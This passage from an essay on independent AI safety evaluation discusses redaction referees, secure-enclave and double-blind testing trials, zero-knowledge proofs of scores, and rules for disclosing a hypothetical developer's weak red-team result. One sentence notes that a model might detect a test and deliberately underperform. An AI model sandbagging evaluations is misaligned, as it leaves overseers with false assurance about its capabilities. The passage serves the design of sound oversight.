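The referee would find some reasons easier to check than others. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some of its safety information could help malicious actors and that some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. An expert can judge fairly well whether a passage explains how to attack a system. It is harder to judge whether a rival would gain from knowing how much computing power a training run used, and the people best able to judge this mostly work for rivals or used to.

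Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that would set standards and could revoke an auditor's accreditation. It might be a suitable body to host the referee. A referee would improve credibility and probably have little effect on whether developers join, because they could still protect real secrets. It would not address free-riding or evidence that the evaluator never saw.

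### Running a test that neither side can read

Evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret from developers, which could train models on them, but testing a model through the developer's normal service reveals every question. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that existing arrangements protect evaluators' secrets particularly badly.

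One solution is a secure enclave, a sealed environment on a computer chip that even the computer's owner isn't supposed to be able to look into. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip. When the enclave starts, it encrypts everything in its memory and uses the built-in key to sign a fingerprint of the software it is running. The developer and the evaluator each check that the fingerprint matches the software they agreed on. The developer then uploads the model in encrypted form, and the evaluator uploads the questions. The enclave runs the test, sends out only the agreed results and shuts down.

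OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, tried this in 2024 with UK AISI and Anthropic. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes using the old public model GPT-2 and five rows from a set of biology questions as stand-ins for the secrets. Agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on the same call. The computers ran for 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and people spent the rest reviewing and approving. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the trial didn't protect anything confidential.

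*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) added a way for customers to check that they are getting the model the auditor tested. The enclave publishes a signed record that ties the result to the fingerprints of the model and the test. A customer who later uses the model inside another enclave can verify that it has the same fingerprint.

They tried this with a compressed version of Llama 3.1, a small public model, and 500 prompts from each of three standard tests. The model answered 51.4% of general-knowledge questions correctly, against 58.9% for an uncompressed version on an ordinary graphics processor. It was also about 100 times slower, because their enclave couldn't use a graphics processor. They put the cost at 21.7 times that of normal use, but their own prices of $5.80 and $0.12 for 100,000 tokens (word fragments) suggest it was about 48 times. The lower figure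 seems to leave out the enclave and compare only the two kinds of processor. They expect enclaves on graphics processors to bring the overhead down to perhaps five times.

### The Gemini trial

In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced the first use of double-blind evaluation on a company's real model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller models. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) reports that the evaluators couldn't see the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and that Google couldn't see the evaluators' questions.

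The technical report *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes the tests. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, used questions on subjects such as cyberattacks, self-harm and chemical weapons. The industry consortium MLCommons had kept these questions in reserve, and no model had ever processed them. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second test with its own questions about harmful content in a Singaporean context. The model ran on a single Nvidia processor in Google's cloud.

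Both sides may also want to hide some of their code, but hidden code could send secrets out of the enclave. The method therefore lets hidden code call only approved functions, none of which can send data anywhere. In the trial, however, Google couldn't rewrite all of its software to meet this restriction, so AVERI accepted some code that nobody outside Google could inspect.

AVERI also had to trust the enclave. An enclave protects its users as long as the cloud company and the chip maker don't conspire against them. In this trial, Google was the cloud company and also owned the model, and its own services signed and checked the enclave's report on its software. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that this required more trust in Google. A trial on another company's cloud would be more convincing.

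The report describes the set-up but gives no scores, so the trial is evidence that the method can work with a real company's secrets, not evidence about Gemini's safety. The largest models also need many processors at once, and the 2024 team warned that the timing of messages between them could leak information about a model. Still, the trial is a big step from GPT-2 and five rows of data. NIST is also working with OpenMined on using its software for evaluations.

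### Mathematical proofs instead of sealed chips

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing the information that makes it true. A developer could publish a fingerprint of its model, run a test, and produce a proof that a model with that fingerprint got a particular score. Anyone could check the proof without seeing the weights or trusting a chip maker. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this on a range of models in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*. But their proofs concern public test questions, so the method protects the developer's secrets but not the evaluator's, and a developer could have trained on the questions.

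It is also very slow for language models. *DiFR* (2025) cites an estimate, extrapolated from one system's performance on a 13-billion-parameter model, that a 2,000-token answer would need about 23 days of preparation and 18 days of proving.

The figures have been improving. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the same system took 388 seconds on a model with 7 billion parameters. A 500-question multiple-choice test with one such proof per question would take about 54 hours, which is tolerable, but a test with long written answers would still take far too long. The paper's own method takes only milliseconds because it relies on weaker assumptions than standard cryptography. Its proofs also include some of the model's internal values and weights, which a developer may not want to reveal.

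*NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer of a model separately. Each proof is under 4 kilobytes, but the experiments used layers much narrower than those of a modern language model. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports 41 to 59 seconds for models with a little over a billion parameters and inputs of 512 tokens, but it is designed to prove how a developer trained a model, not how the model scored on a test.

Frontier models are much bigger than any of these, so for now enclaves are the more practical choice for testing them. But using them requires trusting the hardware, and researchers have found ways to attack enclaves.

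### What the technology can't prove

Neither method shows that a test is any good, so Corvane could prove that its model passed a test that was too easy to be useful. The methods also don't show that the model behaved naturally, since it might detect the test and perform below its ability. They cover only what runs inside the computer, so an evaluator still has to interview staff and read incident logs.

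These proofs also don't show how many other tests a developer took. Trask and colleagues mention a frontier developer that privately tried 27 versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes, and published the best score. Each of the 27 scores could have come with a valid proof. The remedy is to require a public record of every test when it starts, including tests the developer later abandons.

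The technology can support some of the other designs, however. A fingerprint doesn't contain a company's name, so a body could publish code-named results with fingerprints attached, and a trustee could later prove which model each result came from. The two sides decide in advance who receives the results from an enclave. A developer could insist on being the only recipient, but a body could insist that the enclave send the results to the developer, the evaluator and a regulator at the same time, so that nobody could read a bad result and leave before the others saw it.

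### Six developers and one bad result

Suppose a body invites Corvane, Pellam and four other developers, and all six accept. Its experts get past Corvane's safeguards in twenty minutes and need at least six hours for each of the others. Corvane sees its result and asks to leave before the body publishes anything.

After a silent exit, the body can truthfully report that no participant's safeguards were broken in less than six hours. The public, the regulator and the other five developers then think the industry is safer than it is, and Corvane can sell its model without fixing anything.

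If the body announces exits after testing starts, everyone learns that Corvane left at a suspicious moment, but not why. Customers can ask it for an explanation, and the regulator knows which company to investigate. People may still suspect the wrong problem, or believe Corvane if it falsely says it left because of its workload.

If the body uses code names and keeps the results of developers that leave, everyone learns that one of the six lasted twenty minutes. To the public, each company has a one in six chance of being that developer. Pellam can rule itself out, which leaves five candidates. The other five companies may then publish their own scores to clear their names, which would expose Corvane within days. The body would have to forbid this to keep the companies' identities confidential.

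Code-named results can be combined with a trustee who holds the developer's name and releases it after an incident, which adds a threat of exposure. The public sees the code-named result now and learns Corvane's name if someone exploits the weakness. If the regulator is the trustee, it knows the name from the start.

With full disclosure to the regulator, officials learn Corvane's name, the method of attack and that the attack took twenty minutes. They can then press Corvane to repair its safeguards before the model goes on sale. The public learns that one of six developers had a serious weakness. The other five developers get the method of attack, without Corvane's name, to try on their own models. This arrangement improves safety the most because each group can act on the information it receives.

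A referee matters only if Corvane has to stay, or if its contract still binds it after it leaves. In either case, Corvane might ask the body to remove both the twenty minutes and the method, and a sensible referee would allow it to remove only the method. A membership threshold should apply only at the start, because if the scheme needed all six members at every stage, Corvane could block the whole report by leaving.

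Corvane can work all this out before accepting the invitation, so the rules that would reveal the most about its result also give it the most reason to refuse. The table compares what each audience would learn.

| Design | The public | The regulator | The other five developers | Would Corvane have joined? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent exit | Five developers took part, and all lasted at least six hours | The same as the public | The same, unless they notice an empty seat | Probably |
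| Exits announced once testing starts | Corvane left after testing began, but not its result | The same, with a reason to investigate | The same as the public | Only if refusing would cost it more |
| Number only | Six started and five finished | The same as the public | The same as the public | Probably, unless it expects the others to name themselves |
| Code names, with results kept after an exit | One of six lasted twenty minutes | The same as the public | The same, with one fewer suspect each | Perhaps |
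| Names held by a trustee until an incident | The code-named result now, and Corvane's name after an incident | The name at once, if it is the trustee | The same as the public | Perhaps, if it thinks an incident unlikely |
| Full disclosure to the regulator, with a public summary | One of six had a serious weakness | Everything | The method of attack, without the name | Only if it trusts the regulator or has no choice |
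| Membership that starts when enough rivals join | All six names at the start, then whatever the exit rule reveals | The same as the public | The same as the public | Only if it was mainly afraid of going first |
| Redaction referee, if Corvane can't withdraw its result | The twenty minutes, without the method of attack | The same, unless it also gets the full report | The same as the public | Less likely than with a silent exit |
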